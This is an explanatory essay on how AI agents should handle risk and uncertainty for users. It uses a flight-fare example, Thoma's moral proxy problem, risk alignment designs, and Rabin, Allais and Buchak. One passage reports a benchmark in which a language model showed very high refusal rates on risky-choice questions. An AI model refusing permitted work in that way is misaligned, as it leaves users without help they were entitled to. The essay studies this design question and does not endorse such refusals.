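# How artificial agents should decide under risk and uncertainty when they work with people

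## The decision problem and the ideas needed to state it

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions with little human supervision. Some agents book travel or write code for a single user, while others drive cars or trade in financial markets. Nearly all must act before anyone can know the outcome. A driving system estimates where a pedestrian will step next, and a trading system buys before the price moves.

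Decision theory is the study of how to choose well under risk and uncertainty. Its central rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the action whose possible results are best on average, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (the choice of good means to one's ends) and lists four major challenges to it. Two of them, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities, matter a good deal when an agent acts for someone else.

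Most decision theory deals with a single decision-maker who has the beliefs and preferences and takes the action. When an artificial agent works with a person, these roles are divided between them, which causes much of the difficulty in the subject. The agent may have the better estimate of the odds, but the preferences are the person's, and either of them may act next.

### Actions, states and outcomes

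A decision problem has three parts. Actions are the things the chooser can do. States are the features of the world that the chooser does not control but that affect the result. An outcome is what follows from one action in one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, part of its *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are dry but encumbered, wet, and dry with free hands. The walker also needs a probability for each state, which may come from weather records or express how confident the walker is.

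Someone has to decide how much detail the table includes about each outcome. Thoma's *Decision Theory* discusses a test by which the description of an outcome is incomplete if some further circumstance would change how much the person wants that outcome. By that standard, almost every table is incomplete. People use coarse tables anyway, which is reasonable as long as they have grounds to think that a more detailed one would lead to the same choice. An agent that fills in the table for someone else has weaker grounds for thinking so, because it may not know which circumstances that person cares about.

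### From expected value to expected utility

Suppose someone offers a choice between $40 for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, which is $10 more than the sure sum. Over a thousand plays, the gamble would almost certainly earn more than taking the $40 each time. But a single play pays either $100 or nothing, and plenty of sensible people take the $40.

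Daniel Bernoulli gave one explanation in 1738. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, is a lottery ticket with a half chance of 20,000 ducats, on sale for 9,000. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, and it makes sense for a rich man to buy it but not for a pauper. Money has diminishing marginal utility: each further ducat is worth less to a person than the one before. So the chooser should average the worth of the outcomes to the person, their utility, and not the sums of money. In symbols, the expected utility of an action A is

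EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first state, u₁ is the utility of what A leads to in that state, and so on through all the states.

Suppose a person with no savings values any sum of money at its square root, an arbitrary curve but one with the right shape. The $100 is then worth 10 units of utility and the $40 is worth about 6.3. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so this person takes the $40. A sure $25 is also worth 5 units, which makes $25 the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble.

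A person is risk averse about money if their certainty equivalent for a gamble is lower than its expected value, risk neutral if the two are equal, and risk seeking if the certainty equivalent is higher. Anyone who strictly prefers the sure $40 to the gamble has a certainty equivalent below $40 and is therefore risk averse. Someone whose certainty equivalent is $45 is also risk averse, but would choose the gamble. An agent that watches a person make one such choice therefore learns little more than whether the person's certainty equivalent is above or below $40.

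To work out what to do, an agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another for its user, as well as how the user ranks them. In the umbrella example, suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 and the utilities are 10 for being dry and free, 5 for being dry and encumbered, and 0 for being wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the agent should recommend leaving it.

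### Two sources of risk aversion

If the person with the square-root curve has $10,000 in the bank, the certainty equivalent of the same gamble rises from $25 to about $49.94, because $100 hardly matters against savings of that size. The person should then turn down the $40. If they take it anyway, the diminishing value of money, at least on this curve, cannot be the reason.

A second case does not involve money. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to an accident where it will save one person for certain, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second accident would save 1.5 lives on average. Every life counts the same, so additional lives saved do not diminish in value. Thoma expects that many people with time to think would still choose the certain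 rescue, and finds that choice neither irrational nor immoral. Thoma calls this attitude pure risk aversion, meaning that people still dislike a spread of possible results after the value of each result has been fully counted.

Whether expected utility allows for pure risk aversion depends on what utility is. On one account, utility is just the set of numbers that reproduces a person's preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to construct such numbers using an example with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. Because this number is derived from a choice involving a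 lottery, it already reflects any dislike the person has of lotteries.

On the other account, utility measures how good an outcome is for the person, or how far it meets the person's goals, independently of risk. Maximizing average utility then amounts to risk neutrality about goals. Thoma points out that designers of artificial agents usually work with this second account. They write down an objective function, which scores how well things have gone, and build or train the agent to maximize the average score. The agent therefore has a definite attitude to risk that may not have been chosen deliberately. From here on, expected utility is used in this second sense, as the sum of each outcome's value to the person weighted by its probability. Other rules, such as those that give extra weight to the worst cases, are then real alternatives to it.

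*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who each want dinner out. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a meal at a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain they can get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only the odds and how they value the two meals would book the wrong dinner for one of them. Kate may also value reliability, in which case her utilities differ from Nate's, but the assistant would still be missing that fact. Kate is the more typical of the two. In the evidence the paper reviews, from experiments and from economic behaviour in the field, most people are at least somewhat risk averse in most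 situations.

### Risk and ambiguity

Everything so far has assumed that the probabilities are available. If an agent has handled a hundred meetings with the same client and twenty were moved, it has a decent basis for assigning a probability of 0.2 to the next one being moved. With a new client and only an email saying that the date is "probably fine", the agent could assign 0.2 again, but it would have much less evidence for that number.

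The first situation is one of risk, or uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known or agreed. The second is one of ambiguity, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Writers use these words differently. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure, by calculation or from past frequencies, and "uncertainty" for the kind we cannot. "Ambiguity" comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 tied it to the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information" a person has about how likely events are. Here, as in ordinary speech and often in decision theory, "uncertainty" covers both risk and ambiguity.

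Knight thought that people form a probability estimate even in the unmeasurable cases, and that in a one-off decision they treat it like any other probability, according to Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. Readers often take him to have said that people have no probabilities at all in these cases. If Knight was right, the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable cases would make no difference to a single booking. But it does matter to many people. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes bets in which most people prefer known odds to unknown ones in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain. An agent that reports only "20%" in both of the client cases therefore leaves out information its user may care about.

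### Three things the agent may not know

An agent that works with a person may not know how the world will turn out, what the person wants, or what the person will do.

Knight saw the first two in ordinary production. A manufacturer has to estimate what the factory will produce and what customers will want by the time the goods are ready. He added that customers seldom order in advance because they do not know what they will want, "and how much, and how badly". Similarly, the user, the person on whose behalf the agent decides, may have no ready answer when the agent asks how bad a $500 loss would be compared with a $200 one.

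The third kind of ignorance is about how partners will behave. A partner is a person who acts alongside the agent. This is often the user, but a self-driving car's partners also include other drivers on the road. Knowing what partners want is not enough to predict what they will do. In *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making*, Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2022) distinguish how people should choose under risk, for which they give expected utility as the standard, from how people do choose, which involves rules of thumb and predictable biases. An agent that books a ticket for someone needs a theory of good choice. If it has to predict whether a driver will brake, it needs an account of what drivers actually do, including their haste and miscalculations.

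Each kind of uncertainty needs a different remedy. An agent can improve its forecast of flight delays by collecting more data about them, but to learn how much the user dreads a large bill, it can talk frankly with the user about money.

### The fare example

An agent has to book a flight for a user who is travelling to a meeting. Fare A costs $400, and the user can change it for free. Fare B costs $250 but cannot be changed or refunded, so if the meeting moves to another date, the user has to buy a new ticket for $500, for a total of $750. The probability that the meeting moves is 0.2. The two fares are otherwise alike, and the user pays.

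| | Meeting stays (0.8) | Meeting moves (0.2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare A | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Fare B | $250 | $750 | $350 |

The expected cost of B is 0.8 × $250 + 0.2 × $750 = $200 + $150 = $350. An agent that minimises expected cost therefore books B and saves its user $50 on average. In four cases out of five B saves $150, and in the fifth it costs $350 extra. B is cheaper on average when the probability of a move is below 0.3.

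Many people would still want A. Some could not easily find $750 this month, which is Bernoulli's point about the pauper. Others could afford it but dislike the spread, and would pay $50 to avoid it, much as they pay for insurance. The table may also omit something, such as having to explain a $750 flight to an employer. For a cost, the certainty equivalent is the sure price that the user finds exactly as bad as the gamble. The user should have A if their certainty equivalent for B is above $400, and B if it is below. A user who puts it at $420 should therefore have A, while one who puts it at $370 should have B, even though that user is also risk averse, since $370 is more than B's expected cost of $350.

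Neither booking is a mistake yet, because the table doesn't show where the user's figure lies. The outcome won't show which booking was right either. If the agent books B and the meeting moves, the user has had bad luck, but B may still have been the better choice given what anyone knew at the time. The 0.2 is also questionable. Using it for both fares assumes that the choice of ticket doesn't affect the date, but a user with a ticket that can't be changed may argue harder to keep the original date, which would make the meeting less likely to move.

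The first question is whose attitude to risk should decide between A and B. The second is which decision rule to use, first with known probabilities and then with unknown ones. The next questions are how the agent can find out the user's attitude, predict and plan with a partner, and know when to ask before booking. The questions after that are how far people should rely on such an agent, what limits to set on what it may risk, and how to build and test one.

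## Deciding whose attitude to risk the agent should act on

An agent that books a flight acts for one traveller, but the company that built it has decided how it will book for all its users. A choice that makes sense for a single trip can look wasteful over thousands. It is often unclear whom an artificial agent is choosing for, and under risk the answer affects what it should choose. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

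### Thoma's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Artificial agents make choices that matter morally, but nobody can yet sensibly hold the agents themselves responsible. They choose on behalf of people, as proxies.
2. Those people could be "low-level agents", who would otherwise have faced the choice themselves, such as a car's owner or the coordinator whom a rescue program replaces. Or they could be "high-level agents", who can set the behaviour of many machines at once, such as designers and regulators.
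3. A proxy for a low-level agent should choose as that person would after careful thought. As in the rescue example, that can reasonably mean choosing cautiously.
4. A high-level agent faces all the choices together. If there are enough of them and they are independent, always taking the option with the higher expected value almost certainly gives a better total.
5. So the same machine in the same situation may need to be cautious if it acts for its user, and risk neutral if it acts for its designer.

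In one of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in a car coming up behind. Changing lanes gives fewer expected deaths (0.002 against 0.003), but Thoma thinks many people would still stay in the lane to rule out killing two. This appeals to an intuition that some readers won't share, since staying in the lane makes a death three times as likely.

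Suppose a regulator has to settle 100,000 such cases at once. Staying in the lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Similarly, over a hundred emergencies at the rescue centre, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Over this many cases, choosing the cautious option every time looks very hard to defend.

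People often turn down a single gamble but accept a series of a hundred like it, and expected utility theory has trouble explaining both choices in one person. Here the user turns down the single gamble and the designer accepts the series, so neither is inconsistent.

Car owners sometimes have a reason to agree to a mandatory common setting. If every owner can tell a car to put its own passengers first, each may do so, even though all of them would prefer that nobody did. Each owner then gains from a rule that restrains the others. In Thoma's risk cases, however, other owners' settings don't change the odds or the outcomes that one car faces, so a cautious owner gets nothing in return for giving up caution.

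### Ten thousand bookings

In the fare example, fare B saves $50 on average compared with fare A, and the standard deviation of that saving, its typical spread around the average, is $200. Over several independent bookings, the average total saving grows with the number of bookings, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so both reach $800 after 16 bookings.

| Independent bookings | Average saving from B | Standard deviation | Chance that B costs more in total |
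|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $200 | 20% |
| 10 | $500 | $632 | 12% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $2,000 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | practically zero |

Over 10,000 bookings, B loses only if more than 3,000 meetings move. The expected number is 2,000, with a standard deviation of 40. Thoma notes that a single user can benefit from repetition too. If someone takes a trip like this every week, always choosing B would leave them worse off in only about 4% of years.

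However, the strength of this argument depends on who gets the $500,000. If one employer pays for all the flights, it gets the full amount and should buy B. If the bookings belong to 10,000 separate travellers, about 8,000 of them save $150 and about 2,000 pay $350 more. The savings of the 8,000 don't help someone who cannot afford $750 this month. The aggregate argument is therefore weaker for private purchases than for rescues, where a public authority has good reason to care about the total number of lives saved.

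When only money is at stake, the operator can avoid this problem by pooling the risk. It could charge every traveller a flat $360, book B, and pay for any replacement ticket itself. Its expected cost would be $350 per booking, and across 10,000 bookings the average would have a standard deviation of only $2. Each traveller would pay $40 less than fare A and bear no risk. However, travellers would no longer have a reason to resist a change of date, and the operator would lose money if the probability of a change rose above 0.22. Risks to people's lives can't be pooled in this way.

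All of this relies on meetings moving independently of one another, which Thoma states as an assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a strike that moves every meeting, and that without a strike each meeting moves independently with a probability of about 0.158. The overall probability that a meeting moves is still 0.2, and B still saves $500,000 on average. But in a strike B costs $3.5 million more than A, and the standard deviation of the saving rises from $20,000 to about $918,000. Making more bookings does not reduce this risk, because the chance of a strike stays at 5% while the loss grows with every ticket. An operator that could not survive losing $3.5 million should buy some A fares to protect itself, however willing its customers are to take risks.

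Much weaker links between the bookings matter too. If each booking has standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total over n bookings is

σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 bookings and a correlation of just 0.01, that comes to about $201,000, ten times the independent figure.

Agents that run on the same software also share its mistakes. If the true probability of a move is 0.35 and every copy of the agent uses 0.2, B loses $25 per booking on average, or $250,000 in all. Clatterbuck and colleagues make a related point about fast, numerous and correlated automated systems, citing flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading. The designer's position supports risk neutrality in each choice only if the designer has checked what could make all the choices go wrong together.

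### The case for the user and the case for the designer

Thoma's first argument for the user's perspective concerns responsibility. Some writers fear responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. If the only way to close such a gap were to hold users responsible, it would be unfair to blame them for a choice that they could not control and that makes sense only across thousands of cases. The argument depends on that supposition, and in many cases it seems quite possible to hold the designer responsible instead.

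The second argument is based on liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and powerful companies should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and giving each user an adjustable risk setting is one way to respect that. Thoma considers this argument promising, and it seems the better of the two, at least where the user bears the consequences.

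In a talk on the problem, Thoma argues that calling a fixed setting paternalistic begs the question, because a company can only be paternalistic about a decision that was the user's to make.

On the other side, designers do make the compound choice, and to build cautious cars they would have to ignore extra deaths that they can confidently predict. Chance also determines which owner's car meets the stumbling pedestrian, so it seems unfair to blame only that owner when others bought the same car. Holding the manufacturer responsible for all the cars removes that unfairness, and it is then natural to view the decision from the manufacturer's perspective. The drawback is that companies or governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make, and users must live with results they would not have risked.

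In a short piece for the London School of Economics, Thoma says that the right answer may vary with the context. A reader of the piece objected that the user's perspective may give no answer when both options are reasonable. That is true of a user in the abstract, but a particular user usually leans one way, and the agent can act on that if it knows which.

Many developers have meanwhile chosen their agents' attitude to risk without discussing it, by training them to maximise an average score. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models choices between sure amounts and even-odds gambles, and found that the leading 2026 models were mostly closer to risk neutrality than older ones. Several treated each scenario as an arithmetic problem and gave little weight to what was at stake. Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 even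 more so, with very high rates of refusal. A company that builds a booking agent on one of these models inherits that model's attitude to risk.

### Copying the user or offering a labelled tool

Even if the agent acts for its user, it does not follow that it should copy the user's attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma distinguishes three views on choosing for someone else. On the permissive view, the chooser may act on any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the required view, the chooser must act on one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality. On the deferential view, the chooser should adopt the attitude of the person they are choosing for.

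Whether an agent should defer to a person's attitude to risk depends largely on what that attitude is. For example, a patient might have to choose between losing two years of life for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing eighteen, which is an average loss of 1.8 years. The patient would choose the certain loss, but the doctor chooses the gamble, and the patient loses no years. If the patient's caution was only a way to get more years of life, the patient has lost nothing. If the patient also cared about not being exposed to such a gamble, the doctor has taken away something of value. Deference is easy to justify in the second case but much harder in the first, where a cautious patient might even want a doctor who is more willing to take risks.

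Clatterbuck and colleagues recast the dispute as a choice between two designs. A proxy agent, in their narrower sense of the word, represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as it can. With off-the-shelf tools, the developer sets and labels each tool's attitude to risk, and the user chooses one from a menu. The proxy design suits an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, because other people will take its choices for the user's own. Off-the-shelf tools suit jobs in which people mostly want a good result.

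Clatterbuck and colleagues model the menu on the choice of funds in a pension plan. In one set of hypothetical portfolios for 1970 to 2014, the conservative one returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Savers can compare those figures without knowing any decision theory. For travel assistants, the researchers suggest publishing how many flights each assistant's users missed, how long they waited in airports and how their costs were spread.

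A developer can also choose a design in between. The agent can copy the user's attitude to risk within limits, or start from a default that moves partway towards the user's attitude. The developer can also match the agent to people in the user's demographic group, or fix a different attitude for each kind of task, so that the agent is more careful when managing savings than when choosing restaurants.

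Both designs have problems. A proxy is only as good as its measurement of the user's attitudes to risk, and those attitudes may conflict. Someone who takes the safe option in every investment will very probably retire with less, and may be just as anxious about a poor retirement. An agent that copies this person's caution about each investment makes the poor retirement more likely.

A menu is coarse. A "cautious" booking tool that always buys A will overcharge the user who puts B's certainty equivalent at $370. The labels may also be wrong. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), a system in which language models pick shares, an agent told to be risk averse recommended selling a share that it would otherwise have bought. When told to be risk seeking, it gave nearly the same output as when told to be risk neutral, so two of the three labels on a menu built from those prompts would describe nearly the same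 agent.

### When nobody knows the user's attitude

New users have no history, so every design needs a default attitude to risk. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, considers how to choose for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown. Buchak's principle, as Clatterbuck and colleagues quote it, is to assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason until one knows better. Suppose a carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without working seatbelts, but can repair them and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

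Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a client whose adviser was too timid has also suffered a loss, because they missed a chance of higher returns. Giving that loss less weight than a loss of savings is already risk averse, and whether to be risk averse is the question in dispute. People also don't reliably follow the cautious rule in practice. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's choices for others were sometimes more cautious than their choices for themselves and sometimes riskier.

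The objection is sound in principle, but the agent still needs a default, and cost can help decide which one. Some travellers would find it very hard to pay the extra $350 for B if the meeting moved, and few would be much hurt by giving up an average saving of $50. A is therefore a sensible default, though it would not be if it cost $700.

### Limits on reckless settings

Some users will ask for more risk than a developer should supply. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from the duty of care that manufacturers owe their customers. A developer can fail in this duty through recklessness, by knowing about a danger and taking too few precautions, or through negligence, by not discovering a danger it should have found. To avoid negligence, the developer has to test the agent at different risk settings before release and show users the results. To avoid recklessness, it may have to refuse to offer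 some settings. One of their examples is an investment assistant that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies.

They argue that the limit depends on the stakes and the type of task, but do not say exactly where it should be. A user's informed choice relieves the developer of some responsibility, but cannot remove all of it, because people misjudge risks and some losses are irreparable.

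Strict limits can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes take a riskier option for another person even when another option has higher expected utility. This is easier to justify when the person is vulnerable and all the options are bad. For example, a traveller with $300 may be able to buy only Fare B, which is non-refundable, and will lose a job by missing the meeting. A rule that kept non-refundable fares from people with low balances would spare this traveller a possible $500 bill, but the traveller would lose the job. For risks that fall only on the user, a warning and a deliberate confirmation will often be better than a ban. A ban makes more sense when the loss would be ruinous and the user has a tolerable alternative.

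Another question is who should set the limits. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers were more willing to act on a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, safety in production or the needs of clients. Developers with those motives will act when a booking agent angers its customers, but they are less likely to act when it harms people who never bought it.

### Risks that fall on other people

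A car owner's willingness to take risks does not give the owner the right to choose the car's risk setting for pedestrians, who had no say in it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who hates being late, and whose car therefore drives 30 miles an hour over the limit. The car may serve its passenger's aim well, but it endangers everyone else on the road.

Contractualists, who hold that rules must be justifiable to each person who lives under them, disagree about whether the risk itself or only the eventual outcome must be justifiable to everyone. Honouring every individual's attitude to risk at once looks unworkable. Thoma reports Scharding's proposal to judge public risks by the average attitude in the population.

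A case like the lane change may have a simpler answer. Someone who does not know whether they will one day be the pedestrian or a passenger in the other car, and is equally likely to be any of the three people, has a lower chance of dying if all cars change lanes. Even a very cautious person in that position can therefore accept risk neutrality about the number of deaths. The argument for the designer's perspective is strongest here. It is weaker if one group, such as pedestrians, bears most of the danger while another gets most of the benefit. Expected utility, as designers normally apply it, does not account for that unfairness. It treats harming one particular person for certain as no better or worse than tossing a coin to decide which of two people to harm, though many would find the coin toss fairer.

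Other effects on third parties are slower. If many agents bid for flats or shares more boldly than people do, prices may rise, and cautious buyers will have to take more risk or drop out. Some of the people affected may not be born yet. Philosophers have extended Buchak's cautious default to future people, but Mogensen's *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* raises objections. User settings can't deal with harms of this sort, so they are a matter for regulators.

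### Who answers for the result

Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that most apparent responsibility gaps disappear once people see the agent's action as a joint action of the agent, its user and its developer. Thoma doubts that responsibility can be shared so easily. If designers build cautious cars because users want them, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra deaths that result. If they build risk-neutral rescue systems, it seems unfair to blame a local operator when the team saves nobody. Negotiation will not settle the matter, because the parties must first agree whether they are negotiating about one choice or thousands.

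Sharing responsibility can go badly, as it did when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The test driver was formally in charge, but according to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which left almost no time to act. The US National Transportation Safety Board said Uber had disabled a braking system that would probably have prevented the crash. The board named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

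Companies are sometimes held liable for their chatbots' mistakes. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised contrary to company policy, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Thoma's objection is hardest to answer when two parties are supposed to be responsible for the same decision, and much weaker if each is responsible for a different one. The developer of a booking agent can be responsible for the forecast, the menu of settings and the limits, and the user for the setting they choose. If the company's records showed that 35% of such meetings move and the agent told the user 20%, the company is at fault for the $750 bill. If the figures were right and the user knowingly chose the setting with the lowest average cost, the bill is bad luck. A user who was given no choice of setting should not be held responsible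 for it.

### A procedure for choosing

These questions, taken in order, give a workable answer in most cases.

1. *Could the choice seriously harm someone other than the user?* If so, regulators and designers should set the attitude to risk, with an eye to who bears the danger, and the user should not be able to loosen it.
2. *Does one person or body bear the total of many such choices?* If so, the agent should be risk neutral in each, provided that they are close to independent. If one event or one faulty forecast could spoil them all, whoever bears the total should cap the combined loss.
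3. *Does the user bear the result alone?* Then the user's attitude should decide, within limits that rule out ruin where a tolerable alternative exists. A proxy is the better design if the agent speaks in the user's name and can learn the user's attitude well enough. Otherwise a menu of tested tools is safer.
4. *Is the user's attitude still unknown?* The agent should ask if asking is cheap. If it isn't, the agent should take the cautious option unless the caution itself is expensive.

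In the fare example, the traveller is paying and nobody else stands to lose much, so under the third question the agent should use the traveller's own certainty equivalent to choose between A and B. If a company buys 10,000 such tickets with its own money, the agent should book B however cautious the individual travellers are, as long as it doesn't book more non-refundable fares than the company could afford to lose in a strike.

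## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are known

A traveller can say what sure price would be as bad as Fare B, but doing that for every gamble an agent faces would be tedious. So the agent needs a decision rule, a formula that turns an action's possible outcomes and their probabilities into one score. Several rules can recommend Fare A to a cautious user, but their recommendations differ when the stakes grow, when both options share some extra possibility, and when the agent has to choose in stages.

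### Expected utility and its axioms

The oldest of these rules is expected utility with a concave curve for money, one that flattens as the sums get larger. Bernoulli's pauper shows why the curve should flatten, but not why an agent should average the utilities instead of combining them in some other way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered that in 1944 by starting from a person's preferences among lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists their four axioms:

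- *Completeness:* of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* if the person likes the first at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, then they like the first at least as much as the third.
- *Continuity:* if a lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- *Independence:* if the person prefers one lottery to another, they still prefer it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

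Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Their preferences determine that function except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is utility in the first of the two senses explained earlier, so the function already includes any dislike of risk. The theorem therefore permits risk aversion, provided that a single utility function can represent all of it.

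For the fares, a convenient curve is u(w) = −e^(−aw), where w is wealth in dollars. Economists say that it has constant absolute risk aversion, because the coefficient a, which measures the caution, is the same at every level of wealth. An agent can use it without knowing the user's bank balance. The certainty equivalent of Fare B, as a cost, is

(1/a) × ln(0.8e^(250a) + 0.2e^(750a))

This is close to $350 when a is tiny, and it rises with a. It reaches $400 at about a = 0.0021 per dollar, and for any larger a the user should have Fare A.

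### Rabin's calibration argument

A user at the switching point pays $50 to avoid a one-in-five chance of a large bill, which sounds prudent, but the same coefficient also requires the user to refuse any coin flip that could lose about $333 or more, even if the other side pays a billion dollars. Set the utility of the user's present wealth at −1. No prize can add more than 1, because the curve never rises above 0. A loss of L dollars subtracts e^(aL) − 1, which reaches 1 when L is ln 2 / a, the $333 above. The bolder user who put Fare B at $370, and so books it, has a coefficient of about 0.0009 and must refuse any coin flip that could lose about $760 or more.

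Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the problem extends beyond this particular utility curve. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his result, an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, whatever their wealth, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

The argument assumes only that the utility curve is concave. Refusing the small bet means that the next $110 is worth no more to the person than the last $100 they own. Having won that $110, they would refuse the bet again, so the following $110 is worth no more than the last $100 of those winnings. Since later dollars are worth less than earlier ones, that is at most 10/11 of what the first $110 was worth. The value of each further $110 shrinks by at least the same factor, so any amount of winnings is worth at most 11 times the last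 $100 the person owned at the start. Successive losses of $100 hurt more and more, and ten of them together hurt at least 14 times as much as the first, so no prize can make up for losing $1,000.

A defender of expected utility can deny that sensible people refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. With the square-root curve, for instance, people become less cautious as they get richer. But a traveller with that curve prefers Fare A only if they have less than about $780 in all. If a traveller with comfortable savings prefers Fare A, either the table has left something out, such as the awkward talk with an employer, or the traveller is making a mistake, or expected utility is missing something.

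### Allais's choices

Maurice Allais had already argued in 1953 that the rule was incomplete. His best-known example involves two separate choices, which are easiest to picture as draws from 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
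| Second choice: riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. No utility function allows both, because the first preference implies that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), and the second implies the reverse. Within each choice, both options pay the same amount on tickets 12 to 100, and the two choices differ only in what that amount is. Independence therefore requires that those tickets not affect which option a person prefers. Yet they matter a great deal to many people, because they make a guaranteed million possible in the first choice.

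### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak's alternative keeps utilities and probabilities but adds a third ingredient, a risk function r. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the utility of the worst, and adds each improvement weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes the score is

u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)]

where p is the probability of the better one. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that comes half the time gets a quarter of the weight, and the person cares more about how badly things might go.

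Buchak's rule separates the two sources of risk aversion described earlier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It represents the diminishing value of money with a flattening utility curve and pure risk aversion with the risk function, whereas expected utility has to represent both with the curve.

Suppose the traveller values every dollar equally. Fare B then scores −750 + 500r(0.8), and A is the better choice if r(0.8) is below 0.7. With r(p) = p², r(0.8) is 0.64 and B is as bad as losing $430 for certain. If utility is instead the square root of money, the same risk function reproduces both of Allais's choices. The rule also avoids Rabin's argument, because caution no longer has to come from the curvature of the utility function. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the traveller accepts any coin flip whose prize is more than three times the possible loss, whatever the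 stakes.

Cumulative prospect theory also reweights probabilities by rank, but it describes how people actually choose, including their biases, and is not a guide to how an agent should choose for them.

### The defence of expected utility

Defenders of independence have two main replies to Allais. One is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who draws ticket 1 after turning down a sure million gets nothing and also regrets the choice, which is worse than just getting nothing. Once the table includes this regret, the choices no longer contradict expected utility. This is good advice when the regret is real and the user would pay to avoid it. But if designers may add such an entry whenever a choice violates expected utility, no choice could count as evidence against it.

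The other reply, which concerns choices made over time, is stronger. Suppose there is an even chance that the client will cancel the trip, in which case the client pays for either ticket. Otherwise everything is as before. By independence, the possibility of cancellation should make no difference to the choice between A and B, but it does for the traveller with r(p) = p². While the trip is in doubt, A is as bad as paying $300 for certain and B is as bad as paying $282.50, so the traveller plans to buy B. Once the client confirms the trip, A costs $400 and B is as bad as paying $430, so the traveller wants A.

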